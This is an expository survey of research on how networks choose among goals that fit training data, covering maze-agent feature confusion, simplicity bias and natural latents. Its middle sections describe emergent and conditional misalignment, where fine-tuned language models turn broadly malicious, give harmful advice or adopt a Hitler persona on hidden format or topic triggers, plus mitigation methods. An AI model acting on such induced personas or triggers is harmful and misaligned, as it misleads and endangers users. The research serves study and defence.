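If $w$ starts at zero, training on an object $\varphi$ gives any other object $\varphi'$ the value

$$v(\varphi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\varphi'\cdot SS^{T}\varphi}{\varphi\cdot SS^{T}\varphi}.$$

The matrix $SS^T$ therefore measures how similar two objects are for the network. Its diagonal entries give the strength of each feature, and the others show how far training on one feature carries over to another. In the two-feature example, adding an entry of 0.5 that links red to the second hidden variable gives

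$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad SS^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Training on red alone now makes crosses worth $5 \times 1/1.25 = 4$, although the agent has never seen one. Brown and Young call this *feature confusion*, and they also found it in the real agents.

For the real agents, the fitted strengths were 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Diamond is weaker than both red and blue, although shapes are stronger on average. With these strengths, the formula attributes about two thirds of the value of a red cross to cross, and 56% of the value of a red diamond to red. It therefore correctly predicts the direction of both agents' preferences, but understates how strongly the second agent preferred red.

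### How well the model predicts

The model has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, each a network with 4.8 million parameters. Brown and Young measured how far the model's predicted frequencies of the three outcomes (reaching one object, the other or neither) were from the observed frequencies, with 0 for a perfect match.

| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
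| Only the last stage matters | 0.204 |
| No confusion between features | 0.177 |
| No confusion, but pairs of features can have their own value | 0.161 |
| All stages count, but their order doesn't | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Separate feature values fitted to each agent's choices | 0.125 |
| Separate object values fitted to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs that weren't near-ties, and in 79.03% when Brown and Young left out the episodes that reached neither object. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it predicted agents with two stages much better than chance, with an error of 0.185 against 0.378 for chance. This is better evidence than the overall fit because the model had no data on two-stage training.

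Order mattered little on average, since ignoring it raised the error only from 0.151 to 0.153. Ignoring the first stage raised the error much more.

The last two rows test the assumption that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Even when Brown and Young fitted the feature values directly to each agent's choices, the error was 0.125, compared with 0.092 when every object could have its own value. The second fit has more than twice as many free parameters, so it would do better anyway. But letting pairs of features have their own value also helped the model without confusion, so some agents may have valued combinations of features. A sum can't represent an agent that wants only red crosses, because if a red cross is worth more than a red ring, a blue cross must be worth more than a blue ring by the same amount.

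Brown and Young acknowledge that they used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages and a single random seed for each agent. They expect the preference for shape to reflect their use of a convolutional network. The objects were only 16 pixels wide, so how they were drawn may also matter.

The model also depends on observing many similar agents in unfamiliar mazes. Nobody could have computed $S$ from the network's design, so designers would need to run such experiments on a new kind of agent before they could predict its goals. The experimenters also chose the ten features themselves. The model did just as well with eight hidden variables as with ten, which suggests that the agents' preferences varied along fewer than ten dimensions.

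### Shortcuts and simple features

Researchers had already studied the same question in image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a feature a *shortcut* if it works well enough on the training data but fails elsewhere. Many explanations of shortcuts appeal to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple functions.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Their accuracy did not change when the researchers shuffled the photographs, but it fell to chance when they shuffled the digits.

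"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. In artificial data, networks used the simplest feature even when it was less accurate than the others. The bias can therefore favour a rule that fits the training data worse than another available rule, as well as decide between rules that fit equally well.

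*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this result. It repeated the task with digits and photographs, kept only the networks' top-ranked components, and found networks that did use the photographs. So a network may still have learned something about a feature that it ignores when making predictions.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for the cause of such preferences in untrained networks. They showed the networks images of coloured, textured shapes and tested how accurately a linear classifier could read each feature from the networks' internal activity. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as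 before training.

Their networks were convolutional, like Brown and Young's, but favoured colour over shape. The two studies differ in object size, drawing style and task, and no experiment shows which difference matters. A useful test would be to read the features from untrained maze agents and see whether the order matches the strengths in $SS^T$.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separated two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. *Predictivity* is how often a feature gives the right label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract and use it. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the 2023 paper as finding that networks with nonlinear units relied more on available features, especially when deep, and that linear models had no such bias.

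In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) varied the availability and predictiveness of features independently. Each feature was a parity, meaning whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits is odd. Longer strings of bits made a feature less available, and random errors made it less predictive. Transformers, the networks behind language models, handled errors better than plain multilayer networks did, but handled long strings worse. In one test, the data contained five short features that were right 60% of the time and a longer one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network usually failed to use the reliable feature once it was ten bits long. With a constant supply of new examples, the plain networks improved, but the transformers often did worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and were trained with different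 settings, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the network's design.

### The amount of data can change the winner

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will use by treating learning as compression. The cost of a rule $p$ is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to correct its predictions:

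$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N\cdot D(p),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example because the predictions are imperfect. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, and a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule is cheaper up to 2,500 examples, and the shape rule is cheaper after that.

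Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images also had a misleading colour or a small watermark that was hard to learn but highly predictive in training. With more data, networks switched from the colour to the digit's shape in one experiment, and from the shape to the watermark in another. The correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. More data can therefore move a network to the intended feature and later away from it.

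If two rules fit the training data perfectly, $D$ is zero for both, and the rule with the shorter description is preferred however large $N$ is. This happens in ordinary CoinRun training. The wrong goal would incur a penalty that grows with $N$ only if training included levels with the coin out of its usual place.

### Simple in which terms?

The claim that a network learns the simplest goal that fits its training data predicts nothing until someone defines simplicity, and researchers disagree on the definition. Paren lists definitions based on linear pieces, low frequencies, the number of parameters a model needs, how easily a classifier can read the feature before training, and the length of the shortest program. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures all relied on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes a frequency-based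 one instead. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this reliance to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Paren expects the definitions to agree in most practical cases, because they all measure how much information it takes to describe a function.

But the amount of information depends on the terms of the description. In the four-bit example, re-encoding the same information was enough to swap which of "coin" and "end" was the simpler goal. Program length has the same problem. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. That length is constant, so it hardly matters for very long programs, but "coin" and "end" are both short, and the translator could easily be longer than either.

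A network's design and starting weights provide terms for describing goals before training begins, so a goal can be simple for that network. Researchers can test whether simplicity predicts which goal a network learns if they measure simplicity separately from that outcome. Hermann and Lampinen measured it before training. Marty and colleagues trained networks on one feature at a time, measured how quickly they learned it, and then predicted which feature networks would use when several were present. If researchers instead call a goal simple because the network learned it, the claim is circular.

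Brown and Young's two-stage agents show that a fixed ranking of features isn't enough to predict which goal a network picks, because training changes what is simple. A new network needs some training to learn to pursue red things, but an agent that already pursues them needs none.

The persistence of early goals also suggests that a common explanation of simplicity bias is incomplete. According to that explanation, simple functions take up most of the space of network settings that solve a task, so training is more likely to land on one. The settings that solve the second stage are the same whatever the first stage was. If only the share of those settings taken up by each function mattered, agents with the same second stage would have similar goals, but they didn't, at least after 3 million steps.

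Marty and colleagues likewise point out that a rule's description length depends on what the learner already knows. They suggest that pretraining a network on a large and varied body of data shortens the description of complex rules, so the network can adopt them with fewer examples. Their experiments used randomly initialized networks, so they didn't test this.

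## How do concepts a language model already has change what fine-tuning teaches it?

Developers usually build a chatbot by *pretraining* a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then *fine-tuning* it, or training it further, on a much smaller set of example answers. Like any training data, those examples fit more than one goal. But the model already has concepts from pretraining, including concepts of different kinds of people and how they behave, so a few thousand examples can teach it goals that a randomly initialized network would be very unlikely to learn from them.

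### Insecure code and broad malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. In each example, the assistant's code had a security hole that the user hadn't asked for, and the assistant gave no warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

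At least two objectives fit the training data: "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "be malicious". Every training prompt asks for code, so both objectives call for the same answers in training. They call for different answers to other questions, such as what to do when bored.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the requests explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Because the second control changed only the requests, it shows that insecure code alone doesn't produce the effect.

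The models didn't follow the broad reading in every answer. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

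One explanation is that the training data are evidence about what kind of character is answering. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, write the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum over the characters, or *personas*, $p$ that the model can express:

$$P(y\,|\,x) = \sum_{p} P(y\,|\,x,p)\,P(p\,|\,x).$$

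Suppose a model initially gives a malicious persona a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that this persona would hide vulnerabilities in half of its programs, while a helpful persona would include them in 1%. By Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by 50, so three examples raise its probability to about 93%. If the user asks for vulnerable code to teach a class, both personas would supply it, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so this arithmetic only indicates the direction of the change.

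A change in a persona's weight on some prompts must also carry over to others. If fine-tuning changed $P(p\,|\,x)$ only for coding prompts, the model would sabotage code and otherwise behave as before.

### Why the broad goal might be easier to learn

In Marty and colleagues' compression account, when two goals fit the data equally well, a model learns the one with the shorter description. This suggests why the model might learn "be malicious", which is a short description for a model that already has a concept of malice. The narrow goal needs a similar tendency to sabotage plus a condition that confines it to code. That condition doesn't improve any prediction, because the training data contain only code.

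Experiments by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fit this argument. They looked for the smallest change to a model that causes emergent misalignment. They trained an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to a frozen network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest adapter had rank 1 and modified a single weight matrix. A rank-1 adapter can only detect one direction in the network's activity and add one direction in response. Turner and colleagues got 40% misaligned answers from a 14-billion-parameter model, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. According to Nadaf's summary, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes broad misalignment as a solution that training reaches easily.

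Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, looked for the concept inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features and had learned them from pretraining text. Their search had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
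2. They added each of these features to the activity of the original GPT-4o, a technique called *steering*, and measured how misaligned its answers became.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and subtracted them from the misaligned copies, which suppressed the misalignment.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. A GPT-4o copy trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a persona because this makes the bad advice more probable, and that the persona's other behaviors come with it.

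Reinforcement learning also made a reasoning model, o3-mini, broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded bad answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The grader returned only a number, which can't convey a whole character the way 6,000 written answers might. This suggests that the character was already in the model and that the reward only had to select it.

Nadaf tested this more directly by finding the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B's activity before any fine-tuning. The model read identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in its activity reflected how the speaker was described and not what the answers said. These differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning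 on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

But the removal also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the training subject. Nadaf points out that being a reckless adviser in one field may be part of the broad disposition, so the experiment can't show whether the model could have learned the narrow goal without it. The work tested only one model.

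Fine-tuning on text that activates a concept the model already has doesn't always teach the model to act on that concept. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. The search returned stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did. One possible explanation is that an answer given in the assistant's place is evidence about the assistant, while a story about a villain may not be. The experiment doesn't separate that explanation from the effect of machine-written phrasing.

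### Overtraining, damage and measurement

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that emergent misalignment comes from too much training. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in each of two training runs. By the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, the affected models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping there would have avoided the misalignment with at least 90% of the task learned.

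This seems to count against the claim that the broad goal is easier, because we would expect training to reach the easier solution first. Yet overtraining alone doesn't explain why more training on code would make a model talk about violence and not just give worse answers. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that insecure code may weaken a model's earlier alignment, since models that began better aligned deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice caused just as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. The subject of the training data matters too. Vetter and colleagues trained models with only 7 to 27 billion parameters on bad medical, legal and security advice instead of code, and got misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

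Nadaf's measurements support a middle position. The first update from insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the first update from the same code with an educational request, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. Ordinary fine-tuning data also pushed the model in that direction. Much of the movement therefore has nothing to do with the author's intent. After 375 steps, the model trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often as the one trained on plain insecure code, so the original control failed to replicate at this scale.

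Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages the representations that keep personas apart. They asked fine-tuned models to answer questionnaires while playing various characters. The models gave more all-or-nothing answers than controls and answered less consistently under the same persona. In one large model, the activity for different personas also spanned fewer dimensions. If they are right, fine-tuning both selects among the goals a model can express and changes the representations it uses to express them.

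Some reported effects depend on details of the data. Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw similarly fast recoveries with good financial advice, and the recovered model then resisted being misaligned again. But their good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Nadaf notes that Rao and colleagues generated the mismatched answers themselves, so the mismatch doesn't discredit the original finding.

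How answers are scored affects the measured misalignment rate at least as much. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report a rate of 59.1% for one model trained on insecure code, which falls to 4.0% once they remove incoherent answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models and 13 datasets for eight kinds of misbehaviour, and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. "Be malicious" therefore covers a group of goals. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

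### Ninety facts and a poisoned fish

Training data can point to a character without containing anything harmful. In a 2025 paper on what they call *weird generalization*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers to personal questions that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples. Plenty of people like Wagner, but the 90 answers together fit one famous person, and a learner without a concept of Hitler could only have stored them as separate preferences.

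All 90 questions also asked for answers in an unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues found that when a prompt asked for this format, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of unrelated questions. Without the format, it called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. The ordinary training examples ruled out always acting as Hitler, but left open the possibility that the model should do so only when the format appeared.

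Dubiński and colleagues call the same pattern *conditional misalignment* when it affects a model's alignment. In one experiment, they generated recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures with different shares of fish recipes. At 20%, the model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the questions mentioned the sea, it gave misaligned answers to a bored person on a fishing trip 8.7% of the time and to someone who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry 4.3% of the time.

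The data fit the goal "poison fish recipes", which they show directly, and also the goal "harm the user when the subject is the sea". The safe recipes can't separate these goals because none involves fish. Ruling out the second goal would require harmless answers to other questions about the sea. The model can treat a fishing trip like a fish recipe only because it has a concept that covers both.

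Diluting insecure code with helpful conversations had the same effect. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. The rates for GPT-4.1 were higher, at 31.2% and 43.3%, but most of these models would have passed standard tests.

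Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful examples, a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, still ten times the rate without that prompt. The educational control also led to more misalignment than it first seemed to. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had an educational framing like that in the training data, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

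Another method, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, so that the model is less likely to learn it as part of its own character. For the Hitler data, Dubiński and colleagues used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this nearly eliminated the Hitler persona when the instruction was absent at test. Repeating the instruction at test brought the persona back almost 100% of the time. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought it back at a substantial rate. In those runs, the model had learned to adopt the persona in response to something closer to the instruction's wording than to its meaning.

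### Removing a concept during training

All these methods change the data. Helena Casademunt and colleagues instead change the representation that the model uses while it learns. Their method, *concept ablation fine-tuning* (2025), prevents the model from using a chosen concept to fit the data. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual and compare its internal activity with that of the original.
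2. Split the activity into candidate directions. One version uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and another uses the features of a sparse autoencoder.
3. Have a person inspect the candidates and mark those that stand for unintended concepts.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, removing the marked directions from its activity at every step.

For a marked direction $d$ of length 1 and an activity vector $h$, the removal is

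$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d .$$

The new vector has no component along $d$, so the later layers produce the same output however large the original component was. Training therefore can't reduce the error by strengthening that component and has to fit the examples with something else. This is like switching to a coarser feature map.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare the method with their own on a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. The last column shows how often the model wrote vulnerable code on new tasks, which here counts as learning the lesson. The original model wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time.

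| Training method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The better version of concept ablation reduced misalignment by a factor of eight and kept most of the narrow skill. So, at least in this case, the model had been able to learn the narrow goal all along, and it did so when it couldn't use the broad one.

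The method requires someone to know which concepts are unwanted. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it, and a developer who wasn't looking for a malicious persona would have had no reason to mark one as unwanted. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the method also requires a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret its features. A feature's label is a person's summary of the text that activates it, and the feature may not closely match a human concept.

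GRASP, a method from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, tries to find the unwanted concept without labels. After ordinary fine-tuning, the change in a weight matrix is roughly the sum of the updates from all the examples. A malicious tone pushes the weights the same way in every example, while lessons about different vulnerabilities push them in many directions, so the largest single direction in the total change is likely to be the tone. GRASP records that direction, then fine-tunes again from the original model, subtracting each update's component along it. Unlike concept ablation, GRASP leaves the model's existing use of the concept intact and only prevents new reliance on it.

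GRASP also limited the spread of a bias that nobody had planted as a test of malice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%. With GRASP it rose only to 39.7%, and the model's financial answers had more substance than after ordinary fine-tuning.

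The guarantee behind GRASP assumes that the unwanted concept is the same in every example, that the task is varied, and that the pretrained model would assign a low probability to the two appearing together. If developers wanted to teach one consistent trait, such as a particular tone of voice, the largest direction could be the trait itself, and GRASP would stop the model from learning it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction and judging whether it is worth removing, so developers don't have to guess the unwanted concept in advance but do have to recognise it afterwards.

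Misalignment may also emerge despite the removal. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) adds a penalty to fine-tuning whenever selected misalignment features become more active than in a frozen copy of the original model. Features found using bad financial advice also worked for other subjects. Across six subjects, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93% and reduced performance on the training task by 4.14%. When fine-tuning continued for longer, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. Misalignment also rose with further training when Gilligan-Lee and colleagues replaced GRASP's direction with one found from labelled answers, from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two. With GRASP's own direction, it was still 0.0% after three.

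A large network may have features that together replace a missing one, just as two other features together revealed the coin in the four-bit example. Removing a direction therefore makes the representation coarser only if nothing else in the network carries the same information. Steering a model away from a direction, instead of removing it, can even increase the behavior it was meant to reduce. Nadaf reports that when Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned persona during fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%.

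## When must two learners share a concept?

People could recognise the meanings of the persona directions in language models, but those models had learned from human text. It is less obvious that a learner trained on other data would group its observations the way people do.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that it would. The hypothesis comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, and *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* traces its key ideas to posts he wrote in 2020. As Wentworth (2021) puts it in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, most of the high-level concepts that people use are natural, because the physical world contains subsystems whose distant effects depend only on a short summary. Predicting the speed of a sled takes a few variables and not the position of every molecule in it. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

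- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** Many different kinds of learner find and use approximately the same summaries.

He regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a mathematical one. The theorems that follow bear mostly on convergence.

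### The same predictions from different hidden variables

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two learners, Alice and Bob, who predict data with two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two regions of space or two periods of time. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible outcome, but each may explain the data with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Theories that make the same predictions can have entirely different internal structures, so this agreement alone doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob share a concept. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

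The answer depends on two properties. A latent $M$ *mediates* between the parts if they are independent once we know $M$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid M) = P(X_1 \mid M)\,P(X_2 \mid M).$$

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, meaning that once we know the bias, earlier rolls don't help us predict later ones. Until we know it, a run of sixes should raise our estimate of the chance of another six.

A latent $R$ is *redundant* if each part alone determines it, so that $R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a picture of a bicycle is divided into small patches, and we can work out the bicycle's colour from any one of them. Colour doesn't mediate between the patches, however, because even when we know the colour, we can still learn something about a patch's neighbours from seeing part of a wheel in it.

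A *natural latent* both mediates and is redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and because molecular motion is chaotic, two chunks that are far enough apart have nothing else in common. A few molecules aren't enough to estimate the temperature, just as one roll of a die gives little information about its bias while 500 rolls give a lot.

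### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

If $M$ mediates between the parts and $R$ is redundant, then $M$ determines $R$ (Theorem 1). Intuitively, each part contains $R$, and $M$ accounts for everything the parts share.

To prove it, fix a value $m$ of the mediator and let $p$ be the probability that $R = r$ when $M = m$. Because $R$ equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$, these two functions take the value $r$ together or not at all. Given $m$, however, the two parts are independent, so

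$$p = P(f_1(X_1)=r \mid m)\;P(f_2(X_2)=r \mid m) = p^2.$$

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each value of $R$ has probability 0 or 1 given $M$. Therefore $M$ determines $R$.

Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow errors and measure them in bits. Let $H(R \mid M)$ be the average uncertainty about $R$ that remains when we know $M$. The mediation error $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} = I(X_1; X_2 \mid M)$ is the information that the parts still share when we know $M$. The redundancy errors $\varepsilon_1 = H(R \mid X_1)$ and $\varepsilon_2 = H(R \mid X_2)$ measure how much each part leaves open about $R$. The proof in the paper manipulates diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* translates the theorem into ordinary information theory, where the argument is short. Start by splitting the uncertainty about $R$ into what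 $X_1$ would resolve and what it would not:

$$H(R \mid M) = I(R; X_1 \mid M) + H(R \mid M, X_1).$$

The last term is at most $\varepsilon_1$. For the other term, $X_2$ nearly determines $R$, so $X_1$ can tell us about $R$ only what it tells us about $X_2$, which is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$, plus whatever $X_2$ leaves open, which is at most $\varepsilon_2$. Therefore

$$H(R \mid M) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

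### When Alice can count on a translation

Theorem 2 assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the data and that each one's latent mediates between the parts. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural.

If her latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, so Theorem 1 implies that his determines hers.

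For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every mediator Bob could choose. Bob could choose $X_1$ itself, which mediates trivially because $X_2$ gives no further information about $X_1$ once he knows $X_1$. So $X_1$ must determine Alice's latent. He could also choose $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine it too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural.

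The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is necessary here. If her latent were a constant, every latent of Bob's would determine it, but only because a constant contains no information.

The translation may work in only one direction. If Bob uses the exact state of one chunk of gas as his latent, Alice can calculate the temperature from it, but Bob can't recover his latent from the temperature. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they encode the same information. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable.

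Wentworth and Lorell use this to suggest why different learners would adopt natural latents. A learner that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel would tend to keep only the smallest mediator, and one that has to reason reliably when any single input might fail would tend to track what is redundant. They offer these as intuitions and don't prove that any training process behaves this way. They also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A few examples can't single out one meaning among all possible groupings of observations, so a child must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. This is evidence that people group things in similar ways, though the similarity could come from their brains or from the structure of the world.

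Theorem 1 also covers a person and an AI system whose latents are not natural. If the person's concept is redundant and the system's latents mediate, those latents determine the person's concept. The remaining difficulty is that people often care about things that typical sensors don't reveal, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of the online version of *Natural Latents*. The actual wind when the gauge is jammed is one example, because the station's report doesn't determine it.

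### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through the errors with a coin. Carol considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely for the coin's bias. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} = 0$. The median is nearly redundant because the two batches almost always have the same one. Their medians are likely to differ only if the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median. A rough check gives a figure of about the same size. With 1,000 flips, we can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half.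 This has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then at most one bit.

If both redundancy errors are 0.058, the bias determines the median to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, one redundancy error can be set to zero, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits under a normal approximation.

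Neither the bias nor the median is natural. The bias isn't redundant, because no finite batch determines it exactly. The median is a poor mediator, because it accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share, by a normal approximation. Intermediate concepts are possible, such as which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the first batch's share of heads.

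| Concept | Shared information it leaves unexplained | What the first batch would add about the concept for someone who has seen the second |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.9 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Which tenth | 1.0 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Exact bias | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |

A finer concept explains more of what the batches have in common, but each batch is less able to determine it.

### Exact natural latents almost never exist

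If $\Lambda$ is natural, then some feature of one part always equals a feature of the other, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, and the parts have nothing else in common. These two conditions hold exactly only in special cases.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this to older results in information theory. In 1973, Gács and Körner measured how much information two people can each extract from their own data while being certain to agree. In 1975, Wyner measured the information in the simplest variable that explains all the dependence between the two datasets. The mutual information between the datasets lies between these two quantities, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

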